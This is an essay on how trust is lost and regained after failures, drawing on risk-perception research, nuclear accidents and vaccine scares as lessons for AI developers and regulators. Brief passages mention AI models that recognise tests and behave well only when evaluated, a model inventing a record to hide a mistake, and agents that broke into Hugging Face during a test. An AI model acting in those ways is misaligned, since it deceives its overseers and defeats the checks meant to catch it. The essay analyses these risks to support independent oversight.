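Risk researchers use the term "asymmetry principle" for the claim that trust is easier to destroy than to create. The psychologist Paul Slovic reported the best-known test in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993). He asked 103 students to imagine 45 news events about a nuclear power plant, some good and some bad, and to rate how strongly each would affect their trust in the people who ran it.

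On a scale of 1 to 7, 50.0% of the students gave a 6 or 7 to the news that people living near the plant had worse health than average. Only 18.3% gave a 6 or 7 to the news that the neighbours' health was better than average. The good news with the strongest effect was that a board of local citizens would monitor the plant and have the power to shut it down, but only 38.4% gave it a 7.

Slovic gave four reasons for the difference. Bad events are easier to notice, because an accident happens at a particular time and place, while a safe day at a power plant is not news. People also give bad events more weight, and they find the sources of bad news more believable. Distrust also tends to last, because people who distrust a plant avoid contact that might change their minds and interpret later events in light of their distrust. Slovic did not think this made the public ignorant or irrational. He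 saw conflicts over risk as a side effect of participatory democracy, made worse by technological and social changes that destroy trust.

Students had good reason to give less weight to unusually good health near a nuclear plant than to unusually poor health. Radiation can make people ill, but nobody expects a power plant to make its neighbours healthier, so good health nearby probably has some other cause. A more general weakness is that the students were predicting their reactions to hypothetical events. Opinion after real nuclear accidents is a better guide.

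The citizens' board protects residents if the plant turns out to be dangerous, whereas the other good news is only evidence that the plant is safe. Someone who doubts the managers can still hope the board would close the plant in time, so she doesn't have to trust the managers as much. If people feel the same way about AI, a developer might gain more trust by letting outsiders stop a release than by announcing another year without an accident.

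### People who have already made up their minds

The same news affects people differently depending on what they thought before. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports one survey on nuclear power and another on the food supply. People who already distrusted the industry trusted it less than others did after both good and bad news. Those who distrusted the nuclear industry also considered good news less positive than other people did, and thought bad news was more informative.

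Some of this is reasonable, since a person with years of good experience has more evidence to weigh against one accident. But it also means that a good reputation could let a careless company survive a failure that ought to ruin it, and that people might give no credit to a careful company they dislike when it improves.

Prior beliefs could also explain some of the asymmetry. If most people already oppose a technology, bad news will affect the average person more because it fits what most people think. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, examined this by questioning 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, which was unpopular there. People with firm views for or against it mostly interpreted events to fit those views, but people in the middle still gave bad news more weight than good news. An early failure could therefore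 do a new technology particular harm, because many people have not yet made up their minds about it.

Poortinga and Pidgeon also found that people considered some conditions especially important for keeping their trust in the regulation of GM food: labels, public consultation, making companies pay for any damage, and a test that could detect GM produce. Like Slovic's citizens' board, these would give people some control over the risk or a remedy if something went wrong, though none of them would prove that the food was safe.

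Trust can also recover faster than the asymmetry principle suggests. *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* (James and Marks, 2006) used European surveys that asked people in the United Kingdom whom they trusted to tell the truth about biotechnology. In 1996, 40.19% named industry, universities or the government. The share fell to 34.39% in 1999, after a series of alarming news stories, including a scientist's claim on television that GM potatoes had harmed laboratory rats. By 2002 it had risen to 50.30%.

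The surveys questioned different people each time, so they cannot show that anyone who had lost trust regained it. The events were also alarms, not disasters. Other scientists criticised the potato research, for example, and field studies did not confirm an early warning that GM maize pollen might threaten monarch butterflies. When a feared harm doesn't happen, people have good reason to trust again. James and Marks also cite research by White and Eiser, who found that bad news damaged trust less when it concerned policies rather than specific events, or when people thought the risk was low. The British recovery is therefore weak evidence about how quickly trust would return after an AI system killed people.

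### How much one accident should count

Giving an accident more weight than a safe year can be entirely rational. Suppose a well-run operator has a serious accident once in 1,000 years on average and a badly run one has an accident once in 50. If 10% of operators are badly run and residents cannot tell which kind they live beside, the chance that theirs is badly run after an accident is

(0.1 × 0.02) ÷ (0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.69

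So one accident raises the chance from 10% to about 69%. If the year had passed without an accident, the chance would have been

(0.1 × 0.98) ÷ (0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.999) ≈ 0.098

or about 9.8%. A clean year is such weak evidence because even a badly run operator gets through 98% of years without an accident.

Likelihood ratios show how long it would take to undo the accident. An accident is 20 times as likely if the operator is badly run. A clean year is slightly less likely if the operator is badly run, with a ratio of 0.98 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.981. The number of clean years, n, that would cancel out one accident is therefore given by

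20 × 0.981^n = 1

which makes n about 156. A resident with no bias at all would need more than a century and a half of safe operation to return to her original opinion.

Slovic's third mechanism can also be rational. Managers gain from announcing good news, so residents have reason to find it less believable. People who distrust an operator so much that they ignore good evidence about it are harder to defend, because they would never find out if they were wrong.

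Some experimental evidence suggests that people adjust their trust in roughly this way. *Learning to Trust* (2026) studied people learning how far to believe an AI that stated its confidence. When the AI was overconfident, its wrong answers changed people's general trust in it more than its right answers did, with estimated learning rates (the size of the adjustment) of 0.46 for wrong answers and 0.29 for right ones. When the AI was underconfident, the pattern reversed, with rates of 0.14 for wrong answers and 0.51 for right ones. People seemed to give more weight to whichever kind of answer taught them more about the AI. They may react differently to news of a disaster than to repeated feedback in an experiment.

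A failure should reduce trust much less if good systems often fail in the same way. Suppose a good chatbot gets 2% of answers wrong, a bad one gets 4% wrong, and there is a 10% chance that a given chatbot is bad. One wrong answer raises that chance to only about 18%. About 34 right answers would bring it back to 10%, and a regular user might see that many within a day or two.

Operators also don't have to wait 156 years if people can get better evidence than the absence of accidents, such as the results of unannounced inspections. If well-run operators pass 95% of these inspections and badly run ones pass 50%, five passes in a row would outweigh the accident. But if a badly run operator could tell when the inspectors were coming, it might tidy up beforehand and pass as often as a well-run one. A misaligned AI system that recognises tests presents the same problem.

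The calculation assumes that nothing changes after the accident. If the owner replaces the managers, the accident is evidence about people who have left, but an owner who chose careless managers once might do so again. Similarly, a developer that retrains a faulty model can argue that the new one should be judged afresh. That argument is stronger if someone has found the cause of the failure and checked that the retraining removed it.

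### Mistakes and lies

People judge dishonesty differently from incompetence, according to research that Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) drew on in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*. One poor performance doesn't prove much about someone's competence, because a skilled person can have an off day, whereas an unskilled person could hardly produce a brilliant performance. One honest act doesn't prove much either, because a dishonest person may behave honestly when someone is watching. But people believe that an honest person would not embezzle money under any circumstances, so a single theft is enough for them to judge someone dishonest.

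To find out how people can repair trust, Kim and colleagues asked 200 students to play a manager hiring a tax accountant. The students watched an interview in which the recruiter mentioned that the applicant had been accused of understating a client's income on a tax return in her last job. Some students heard that she had not known the rules well enough, and others that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

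Apologizing generally worked better than denying when people were accused of incompetence, but denying worked better when they were accused of dishonesty. An apology for dishonesty confirms what people fear, so the promise to improve does not help much. Neither response seemed to restore trust completely.

In a second experiment, 444 students also learned whether an official investigation had found the applicant guilty. On most measures, students trusted an applicant found guilty of dishonesty about as much when she had falsely denied it as when she had confessed. Kim and colleagues considered this irrational and warned that it gives dishonest people a reason to deny everything.

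The participants were students judging a fictional accountant they had just met, and the public might punish a large company's lies more severely. But if the public reacted the same way, a developer that had knowingly released a dangerous model would do better to deny it than to admit it. The developer would also want people to see the release as an honest mistake. Outsiders need someone who can investigate what the developer knew, because the accident may look the same whether or not the developer knew the model was dangerous.

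Whether the operator in the earlier example disclosed its accident should greatly affect how people judge it. Suppose well-run operators promptly disclose 90% of their accidents and badly run ones disclose 30%. If the operator disclosed the accident, the chance that it is badly run is about 43% instead of 69%. If it hid the accident and somebody else exposed it, the chance is about 94%, assuming that hidden accidents are exposed equally often for both kinds of operator. People who react equally strongly in both cases ignore useful evidence and give operators less reason to be open.

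An AI model's failures can resemble either kind. A model that misreads a handwritten prescription has made a mistake that even a perfectly aligned model might make. Inventing a record to cover up the mistake is closer to dishonesty, and one confirmed case should worry people much more. Dozens of honest records would not cancel it out, because a deceptive model would also keep honest records when it had nothing to hide.

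People can misjudge AI when they judge it as they would a person. A study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) found that people conclude too much when an AI fails at something humans find easy. An adult who could not count the letters in a word would probably be a poor lawyer, but an AI that makes this mistake may still be good at finding errors in contracts. People also conclude too much when an AI succeeds at something humans find hard, so judging AI this way can create too much trust as well as too little.

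### When one AI's failure counts against others

A failure can also damage trust in systems that had nothing to do with it. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies of this effect, with 3,724 participants. In one, people read about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, and the second group rated a person doing that job. On a scale of 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

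The gap was modest but appeared repeatedly, including among people who worked in technology. Longoni and colleagues trace it to a belief that algorithms are all much alike. When they told participants that different states used different contractors, whose algorithms had little in common, the ratings for algorithms and people became nearly the same (4.64 and 4.45).

The gap also disappeared when people learned that the second algorithm would only assist an official, who would make the final decision. That reassurance is justified if the official has the time and knowledge to overrule the algorithm. An official who approves hundreds of its recommendations a day may catch very few mistakes, but the public could find this just as reassuring.

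Loss of trust can extend to the organisation that uses the system. In another of the studies, people read about a failure by either an algorithm or a person at one police department, then rated their trust in a different department that used the same kind of decision-maker. Average trust was 2.52 when the department used an algorithm and 4.02 when it used a person. Some of this difference may reflect a general dislike of police algorithms, because the study had no comparison group that hadn't read about a failure.

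Misconduct can spread blame even further. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) described an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person, that deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. In an experiment with 720 people, participants thought worse of assistants of the same kind in general, with no significant difference between chatbots and humans. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and participants judged all AIs and all humans, not just assistants. This time their opinion of AIs fell after one AI's misconduct, but their opinion of humans did not fall after one person's.

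People know many humans, so it makes sense that one saboteur would not change their view of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues asked about moral character rather than willingness to rely on an AI, but if people think worse of all AIs after one misbehaves, they may well trust careful developers less too.

Whether this is fair depends on what caused the failure. If one copy of a model misbehaves because of a fault in its training, every other copy has the same fault, and people should trust all of them less. Models from rival developers may also have the fault if their training was similar. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, for example, it was reasonable to ask whether other companies' agents would do the same. But an accident caused by one hospital connecting its system to the wrong database is almost no reason to distrust systems elsewhere.

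When the public blames every developer for one company's failure, a careful company suffers from its rivals' carelessness and benefits less from its own caution, so it has a reason to support strict rules for the whole industry.

### When one failure should be enough

How people should respond to a failure depends both on what it revealed and on how much harm another one would do. In the earlier example, the accident raises the chance of another one in the following year from about 0.29% to 1.4%. Suppose an accident does 200 times as much harm as the plant does good in a year. Before the accident, the expected yearly harm was about 0.6 times the benefit, so the plant was worth running. Afterwards, it is about 2.8 times the benefit, and residents should want the plant closed until they have better evidence that it is safe.

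If an accident did only 20 times as much harm as the plant does good in a year, the expected harm would still be less than a third of the benefit. Residents could reasonably keep the plant open while asking for new managers, even though they thought it was probably badly run. So one failure can end people's trust in an operator without making them give up what it provides. They would have to give it up sooner if the next failure might be far worse than the first, as it might be with an AI system gaining access to more important work.

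A developer that lies about a danger should lose the public's trust even if nobody was hurt. Outsiders depend on its word for much of what they know about its models, including the ones that have never failed. The lie removes much of the reason for thinking those models are safe, though it does not show that they are dangerous. The developer would then need to let people with no stake in the company check its claims, and an apology or a few years without an incident would not be enough.

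A failure should not end trust if good developers often have similar ones, or if the developer reported it promptly and an outsider has confirmed that the cause is gone. People may still want to punish the developer, especially if somebody was hurt, and it should compensate the victims. But if the public is as quick to abandon a developer that admits a failure as one that hides it, the next developer to find a serious fault will have little reason to report it.

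## Nuclear power and the regulator the public could not judge

Nuclear power is a good test of whether people can recognise a bad regulator before an accident exposes it. For decades, people living near reactors relied on officials who told them the plants were safe. After the worst accidents, investigators went through the officials' files and found out how well founded those assurances had been.

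Among other things, they looked for regulatory capture, which happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery if officials hope to work for the industry later, depend on it for information, or share its belief that the technology is good for the country.

### Japan before the accident

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and a tsunami then flooded most of its backup generators. Three reactors overheated and melted down, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for a wave of about 6 metres, but the tsunami was about 14 metres high.

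Japanese officials had long assured the public that such an accident could not happen there. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, which inspected the reactors, was part of the economy ministry, whose job included promoting nuclear power. In 2010 the ministry planned to raise nuclear power's share of electricity from 26% to nearly 50% by 2030. Staff moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry, and retired officials often took jobs with power companies.

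Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent commission, which concluded in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The agency and the company had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity, but the agency had not made TEPCO act. In the early 1990s, when a safety panel was considering whether plants had to prepare for a long power failure, officials had asked the power companies to write the explanation of why they didn't have to. The agency ignored several requests for evidence of this, and the commission had to use its legal power to demand documents to get it.

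### What outsiders could have noticed

Some of the most important evidence was secret. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, but the company did not give the agency this figure until four days before the disaster.

But anyone could see that the agency belonged to a ministry that wanted more reactors, a conflict of interest that gave reason for doubt by Anderson's criteria. An accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura had killed two workers in 1999, and a burst of steam at the Mihama plant had killed at least four in 2004. The seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi had warned in 1997 that an earthquake could cause a nuclear disaster. Geologists had also found sand that a huge tsunami carried far inland in 869, and one of them raised this finding at a meeting of the agency's own experts in 2009.

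In 2007 a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency judged that the Japanese regulator was effectively independent of the officials who promoted nuclear power, though it suggested making this clearer in law. A citizen who followed Goldman's advice to consult outside appraisals would therefore have found a favourable one from the most obvious source.

The regulator's place in the ministry was not decisive evidence either. The United States separated nuclear regulation from promotion in 1975 but had a serious accident four years later. French reactor inspectors worked under the industry minister for many years, and France has had no disaster like Fukushima.

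The agency's treatment of a whistleblower was more informative. In 2000 an inspector who had worked for a contractor told the government that TEPCO had falsified safety records. Officials gave his name to TEPCO, and the public did not learn about the falsification until 2002. A sound regulator might be slow, but it would be very unlikely to identify an informant to the company he had accused. In Goldman's terms this evidence had a high likelihood ratio, and newspaper readers could understand it without knowing about reactors.

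Most Japanese people had doubts about nuclear regulation. *Public perceptions of climate change and energy futures* (Poortinga, Aoyagi and Pidgeon, 2013) compared national surveys in Japan and Britain. In January 2007 only 19% of Japanese respondents agreed that current rules were sufficient to control nuclear power. The Diet commission later showed that the rules had not been sufficient.

However, people's doubts are evidence of a bad regulator only if people doubt bad regulators more than good ones. In 2005, 68% of British respondents were not confident that their government regulated nuclear power adequately. If the British regulator was sound and these figures are typical, people are only about 1.2 times as likely to lack confidence in a bad regulator as in a good one. Hearing one neighbour's doubts should then raise the chance that a regulator is bad from 50% to about 54%. The comparison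 is rough because the two surveys used different questions and nobody has shown that the British regulator was sound.

Doubts also did little to make the plants safer, because the doubters could not demand TEPCO's calculations or order it to move its generators. The Diet commission exposed the collusion in only about seven months, but Japan had no investigator with the commission's powers before the accident. This is good evidence for having a check that does not depend on the developer. The accident is also a warning against relying on a record of safe use, because Fukushima Daiichi had operated for 40 years without a disaster.

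### What Japan changed

In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the economy ministry. The law restricted officials' return to ministries that promote nuclear power. The new authority applied stricter standards to old reactors as well as new ones, and the reactors had to stay closed until they complied.

The authority has since made decisions that a captured regulator would probably have avoided. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from operating its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of poor security, and it kept the ban in place until the end of 2023. In 2024 it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because there might be an active fault beneath it. Each decision cost a power company a great deal of money, so these decisions gave outsiders better evidence of the authority's independence than its legal status did.

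The separation is not complete. A 2023 law gave the economy ministry the power to decide whether reactors may run for more than 40 years, but the authority must still approve their safety. In January 2026 another company, Chubu Electric, admitted that it might have chosen earthquake data improperly when applying to restart its Hamaoka plant. The authority had started asking questions after a tip-off, so even a much better regulator still depended partly on informants.

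Japan's wider government may have learned less. International House of Japan's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022) questions what the country had learned, because its response to COVID-19 lacked an effective chain of command and officials were slow to switch to emergency work.

### Opinion after three accidents

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 began when a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. Part of the reactor's core melted. People nearby received less radiation on average than from a chest X-ray, but support for building more nuclear plants was much lower afterwards. That reaction may have been reasonable, because the accident showed that the industry was bad at learning from its own failures. The same kind of valve had stuck at an Ohio plant in 1977, and an engineer at the manufacturer had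 warned that operators might make the same mistake, but the warning did not reach them.

The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was far worse. Soviet officials had kept secret an earlier accident at a reactor of the same type, so citizens had almost nothing to judge their regulator by.

The table compares opinion before and after the three accidents. The American figures come from CBS News polls, and the others from Poortinga and colleagues.

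| Country and accident | Opinion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Three Mile Island | Approve of building more nuclear plants | 69% (1977) | 46% (1979) |
| United States, Chernobyl | The same | 46% (1979) | 34% (1986) |
| United States, Fukushima | The same | 57% (2008) | 43% (2011) |
| Japan, Fukushima | Current rules are sufficient to control nuclear power | 19% (2007) | 9% (2011) |
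| Japan, Fukushima | Would accept new plants to help tackle climate change | Just over 30% (2007) | Just over 20% (2011) |
| Britain, Fukushima | The benefits of nuclear power outweigh the risks | 38% (2010) | 41% (2011) |

Several years separate some of these polls, so the accidents may not explain the whole change. The 2011 British survey was also done online, while the earlier one used interviews at home. Still, there is no sign that Fukushima turned the British against nuclear power. Poortinga and colleagues suggest that people in Britain may have thought the accident's causes were unlikely to occur there. They cite research after Chernobyl which found that attitudes depended on whether people blamed that reactor and its operators or nuclear technology in general.

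These surveys questioned different people each time, but *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (Visschers and Siegrist, 2013) reports a survey of the same 790 people in Switzerland five months before the Fukushima accident and directly after it. Both trust and acceptance fell. But people's earlier trust strongly influenced their trust after the accident, and they still considered the benefits of nuclear power when deciding whether to accept it.

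The Fukushima accident in March 2011 did not make Swiss reactors more dangerous, but the Swiss learned from it that a rich, technically advanced country could regulate its reactors badly. Some loss of trust was therefore reasonable. A year later, trust in the Swiss authorities and plant operators had largely recovered, even though opposition to nuclear power was stronger than before the accident, so people can evidently regain trust in a regulator without wanting the technology it regulates.

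Swiss voters later expressed more specific views in two referendums than a poll question allows. In November 2016 about 54% voted against closing the country's reactors early, and in May 2017 about 58% approved a law that banned new ones. They were willing to keep the reactors they had, under the existing regulator, but did not want more.

### Why support rose again

Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that 61% of Americans favoured nuclear power in March 2025, one point below the 2010 record. Gallup has found a majority against it only once, in 2016, when gas was relatively cheap. Bisconti Research (2026), a commercial pollster, found that Americans who thought energy was a more serious problem were also more favourable to nuclear power.

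People are more cautious when a reactor might be built near them. In Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), 46% wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, up from 39% in 2021, but 53% opposed a plant in their own area. Local opposition was still weaker than in the five polls Gallup took between 2001 and 2007.

None of these questions measured trust in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation limits, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners. Supporters thought the commission had been needlessly slow, while critics feared it would lose its independence. Anyone who inferred from rising support for nuclear power that the regulator was sound would have missed this dispute.

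Energy prices also seem to have changed opinion in Japan. In February 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made imported fuel more expensive, a poll by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun found that 51% favoured restarting reactors, the first majority it had recorded since the disaster. Power companies had restarted 14 reactors by the end of 2024. In January 2026 TEPCO restarted one at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its first since 2011.

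Germany shows how far policy and public opinion can differ. Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's reactors in 2010, but after Fukushima and large demonstrations it decided to close them all by 2022. The last three kept running until April 2023 because of the energy crisis. By then 59% of Germans thought the exit was a mistake, according to a poll for the broadcaster ARD.

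The price of gas explains the later rise in German support for nuclear power better than the reactors' safety record does. The reactors had run for decades without a disaster, but their record was equally clean in 2011, when the government decided to close them. People may similarly accept an AI system because they badly need what it provides, and people reading an opinion poll could mistake that need for trust.

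### France and the United States

People can accept nuclear power without thinking it is safe. In *Nuclear power and the public*, Slovic, Flynn and colleagues (2000) compared the United States, which had stopped ordering new reactors, with France, which got about three-quarters of its electricity from them. People in both countries thought the risks were high, but the French had more trust in the scientists, officials and companies responsible for nuclear power, saw a greater need for it, and were more willing to leave decisions to experts and the government.

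Within each country, people who trusted the authorities more tended to see less risk. But the French as a whole trusted the authorities more and did not see less risk. Trust can therefore make people think a danger is small, or lead them to accept one they still think is large. A French citizen might have believed that reactors were dangerous but that the engineers knew how to handle them.

However, trust may not be the main reason the French accepted nuclear power. *Perception of Nuclear Energy and Coal in France and the Netherlands* (Wiegman, Gutteling and Cadet, 1995) found that French respondents saw more risk in nuclear power than Dutch ones did, but also more benefit. The respondents were scientists and social scientists, so they may not have thought like the general public. Still, France had little oil or gas of its own, which gave people there an obvious reason to want reactors whether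 or not they trusted the people who ran them.

The French case supports the view that the public may rely on competent institutions, because it shows that a democracy can accept a dangerous technology on that basis for decades. But it is mainly evidence of descriptive legitimacy, because the public might have trusted the experts just as much if those experts had been hiding something, as Japanese experts were.

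French officials lost some people's trust after Chernobyl, when they played down the radioactive cloud that drifted over France. Citizens responded in 1986 by founding CRIIRAD, a laboratory that makes its own radiation measurements. SciPod (2023), which summarises research by Markku Lehtonen and colleagues, describes such mistrust as "civic vigilance" and reports that the French and Swedish states have supported it. In one poll after Fukushima, cited by Ramana (2011), 57% of French respondents favoured giving up nuclear power, though he warns that polls with different questions are not strictly comparable.

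France's nuclear regulator became independent of the government in 2006. In 2015 it announced that steel in the new Flamanville reactor had a defect, which embarrassed a largely state-owned industry. The announcement was better evidence of the regulator's independence than any assurance could have been, as was bad news from Japan's regulator after 2012. French people today have better reasons to trust their regulator than their parents had, even if they trust it less.

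### Towns that could say no

Nuclear waste remains dangerous for many thousands of years, so nobody can wait to see whether a burial site works before deciding to trust it. The United States, Finland and Sweden all planned deep underground repositories, but gave local people very different powers.

The American government was meant to compare several sites. In 1987 Congress told it to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power plants and little influence in Congress. Nevadans also remembered that officials had told them fallout from the nuclear bomb tests in their state was harmless. Nevada objected in 2002, as the law allowed, but Congress overruled it. The state kept fighting the project, and the Obama administration abandoned it in 2010. In 2014 the regulator's staff concluded that the design met the requirements for keeping the waste safe after the site was closed,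 but this did not revive the project.

In Finland, a nuclear waste repository needed the host town's consent. Eurajoki's council voted 20 to 7 in favour in 2000, and parliament approved the plan 159 to 3 in 2001. Swedish municipalities could also refuse, although the government could override them in exceptional cases. Voters in two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, rejected further work in the 1990s, and the waste company went elsewhere. It eventually chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, whose council voted in favour in 2020.

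Swedish councillors had sources of information other than the company. Public money helped environmental groups study the plans, and critics questioned whether the copper canisters would last as long as the company claimed. In 2018 an environmental court advised the government not to approve the repository without more evidence about the canisters. The company provided more evidence, the regulator was satisfied, and the government approved the repository in 2022.

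This comparison strongly supports the view that the public must authorise a dangerous technology. In Nevada, a favourable safety review could not make up for residents having no power to refuse the decision. The Swedish case also supports independent checks, because paying critics to examine the proposal helped the councillors judge it.

Besides the right to refuse, another difference was that Eurajoki and Östhammar already had nuclear plants, so many residents worked in the industry or knew people who did. Finns also tend to trust public institutions, but a society with a lot of confidence in its experts may stop watching them. *Healthy mistrust or complacent confidence* (Lehtonen, Kojo and colleagues, 2021) examined Finnish and French newspaper coverage of the repositories because of this risk. The right to refuse does little to protect a town if nobody looks for reasons to use it.

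An AI company could not copy the Nordic approach town by town. A town can protect its residents by refusing a repository because most of the danger is local, which is not true of a powerful AI system.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The public had better ways of checking nuclear power than it has of checking AI. Physicists understand chain reactions well enough to calculate how a reactor will behave in most conditions, and engineers who knew the design could explain why the cooling failed at Fukushima. Nobody can yet calculate from a model's internals how it will behave in a new situation.

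Outsiders could also collect their own evidence about reactors. Geologists didn't need TEPCO's permission to dig for sand left by an old tsunami. On 28 April 1986, before the Soviet Union had announced the accident at Chernobyl, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. The Swedes soon worked out that the radiation had come from the Soviet Union, which admitted the accident that evening. After Fukushima, Japanese volunteers built their own radiation detectors and published a map of the readings, but outsiders have no comparable instrument for detecting misalignment in an AI.

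An AI regulator's honesty may be no harder to judge than a nuclear regulator's. People can see whether it reports to officials who promote the industry, protects whistleblowers and makes decisions that cost companies money. In Japan, some of these signs were visible years before the Fukushima accident. Such signs would help less in judging whether an honest regulator could detect a misaligned model.

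Even dishonesty is easier to uncover at a nuclear plant than in an AI model. In 1991 and 1992 TEPCO staff secretly pumped air into the steel vessel around a reactor at Fukushima Daiichi so that it would pass a leak test. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, creates a similar problem because the model could behave well only during tests. But the TEPCO staff knew what they had done, and any of them could have told the truth. If a model cheated this way, there might be nobody at the company who knew.

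## Vaccine failures and how authorities answered them

After a nuclear accident, it is hard to tell how much trust people lost because of the accident and how much because of how officials handled it. Vaccines make this a little easier, because several countries have often used the same vaccine and faced the same fears about it but responded differently. Some vaccines have also frightened people without harming anyone, and these cases show how a response affects trust when there was no failure.

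### A polio vaccine that gave children polio

On 12 April 1955, researchers in the United States announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine had worked in a large trial, and the government licensed it the same day. Five companies released several million doses. Two weeks later, vaccinated children in California and Idaho were getting polio and passing it on (Offit 2005, *Companies, Courts, and the Cutter Case*).

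The polio vaccine was supposed to contain only killed virus, but some batches from Cutter Laboratories contained live virus. According to *Vaccine Hesitancy*, 120,000 children received the live virus, 200 were left permanently disabled and ten died. The batches had passed the required safety tests. Treanor (2006), reviewing Offit's book *The Cutter Incident*, says that the manufacturers did not completely understand the process for killing the virus. In 1954 a government scientist, Bernice Eddy, found that some of Cutter's vaccine paralysed monkeys, but her superiors did not tell the committee that advised on licensing.

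The authorities acted quickly once children fell ill. On 27 April the Surgeon General asked Cutter to withdraw its vaccine, and in early May he suspended the whole programme while officials inspected every manufacturer. They required better filtering and more sensitive tests, and vaccination resumed within weeks. A new surveillance unit tracked cases and reported regularly.

Opinion polls from the time don't reliably show how many parents lost confidence in the vaccine. But recorded polio cases fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to about 5,500 in 1957, which could hardly have happened if most parents had refused it. Officials could tell parents which company had made the bad batches and what had changed since. Parents were also terrified of polio, so some may have gone back to the vaccine because they needed it, whether or not they trusted the people who had approved it.

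### A dengue vaccine in the Philippines

Dengue is a viral disease spread by mosquitoes, and a second infection is often worse than the first. In April 2016 the Philippine health department began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, a new vaccine made by the French company Sanofi. In November 2017 Sanofi announced that the vaccine could lead to more severe dengue in people who had not had the disease before vaccination, and the government suspended the programme.

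By then more than 830,000 children had received at least one dose, according to *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*. Researchers thought that 80 to 85% of children in the programme's areas had already had dengue, which leaves roughly 125,000 to 166,000 vaccinated children who had not. Nobody had tested the children beforehand, so parents couldn't know whether their child was in danger. When a vaccinated child became seriously ill, many people blamed the vaccine, though it was hard to tell whether it was the cause because it only partially protected children who had already had dengue.

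Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo (2018), in *Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare*, compared surveys from 2015 and 2018. The share of people who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93% to 32%. Strong agreement that vaccines are safe fell from 82% to 21%, and that they are effective from 82% to 22%. These questions were about vaccines in general, not Dengvaxia specifically. The fall is smaller if we include everyone who agreed at all. For importance, that share fell from 99.5% to 76.2%, according to an anonymous 2021 repost of the study's chart caption, so many people seem to have become less sure of vaccines without rejecting them.

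Other countries responded to Sanofi's announcement by updating their guidelines and labels, according to *Dramatic drop in public confidence after Philippines dengue vaccine controversy*, a press release from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. In the Philippines, the announcement became a political fight. Larson told VOA that people saw it as a chance to attack the previous government for buying the vaccine.

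That comparison makes the response look more decisive than the evidence supports. Only the Philippines and the Brazilian state of Paraná had given Dengvaxia to the public on a large scale, so few parents elsewhere had any reason to be angry. Some Filipino doctors had also warned the government about the danger before the programme began. Parents had good grounds for thinking that officials had been hasty, and it was reasonable to wonder what else the same department had rushed.

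Parents had much less reason to doubt older vaccines, which had decades of evidence behind them, and doubting them was dangerous. In September 2019 the Philippines declared its first polio outbreak in 19 years, which *Philippine disease outbreaks linked to vaccine fear* traces partly to parents' worries about safety. Routine vaccination had been declining before the Dengvaxia announcement, so the scare was probably not the only cause. Vaccine confidence had begun to recover by 2019 but was still below its 2015 level, according to *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake*.

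### A vaccine Japan stopped recommending

Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes most cervical cancer, and a vaccine can prevent infection. *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries* (Ellingson, Vu and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts of what happened when people came to believe the vaccine had made girls ill. In all seven countries, investigators later found that the vaccine was not to blame.

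Japan began paying for the HPV vaccine in 2010, and 70 to 80% of girls in the target group received it. In March 2013 the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* reported on a teenager who had trouble walking and doing maths after her vaccination. Campaigners publicised other cases, and videos of the girls spread. A government review committee examined the cases in May and found no sign that the vaccine was dangerous. In June it suspended the official recommendation anyway, and within a year coverage fell below 1%.

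The committee concluded in December that the symptoms were unrelated to the vaccine. Newspapers ran headlines saying, in effect, that the committee was telling the girls their illness was imaginary, and the government left the suspension in place. This sequence repeated for years. Japan did not resume its recommendation until April 2022, when it also offered the vaccine to women who had missed it. By 2024 coverage was still only 39%. The fall in coverage means an additional 5,000 deaths from cervical cancer, according to one modelling estimate.

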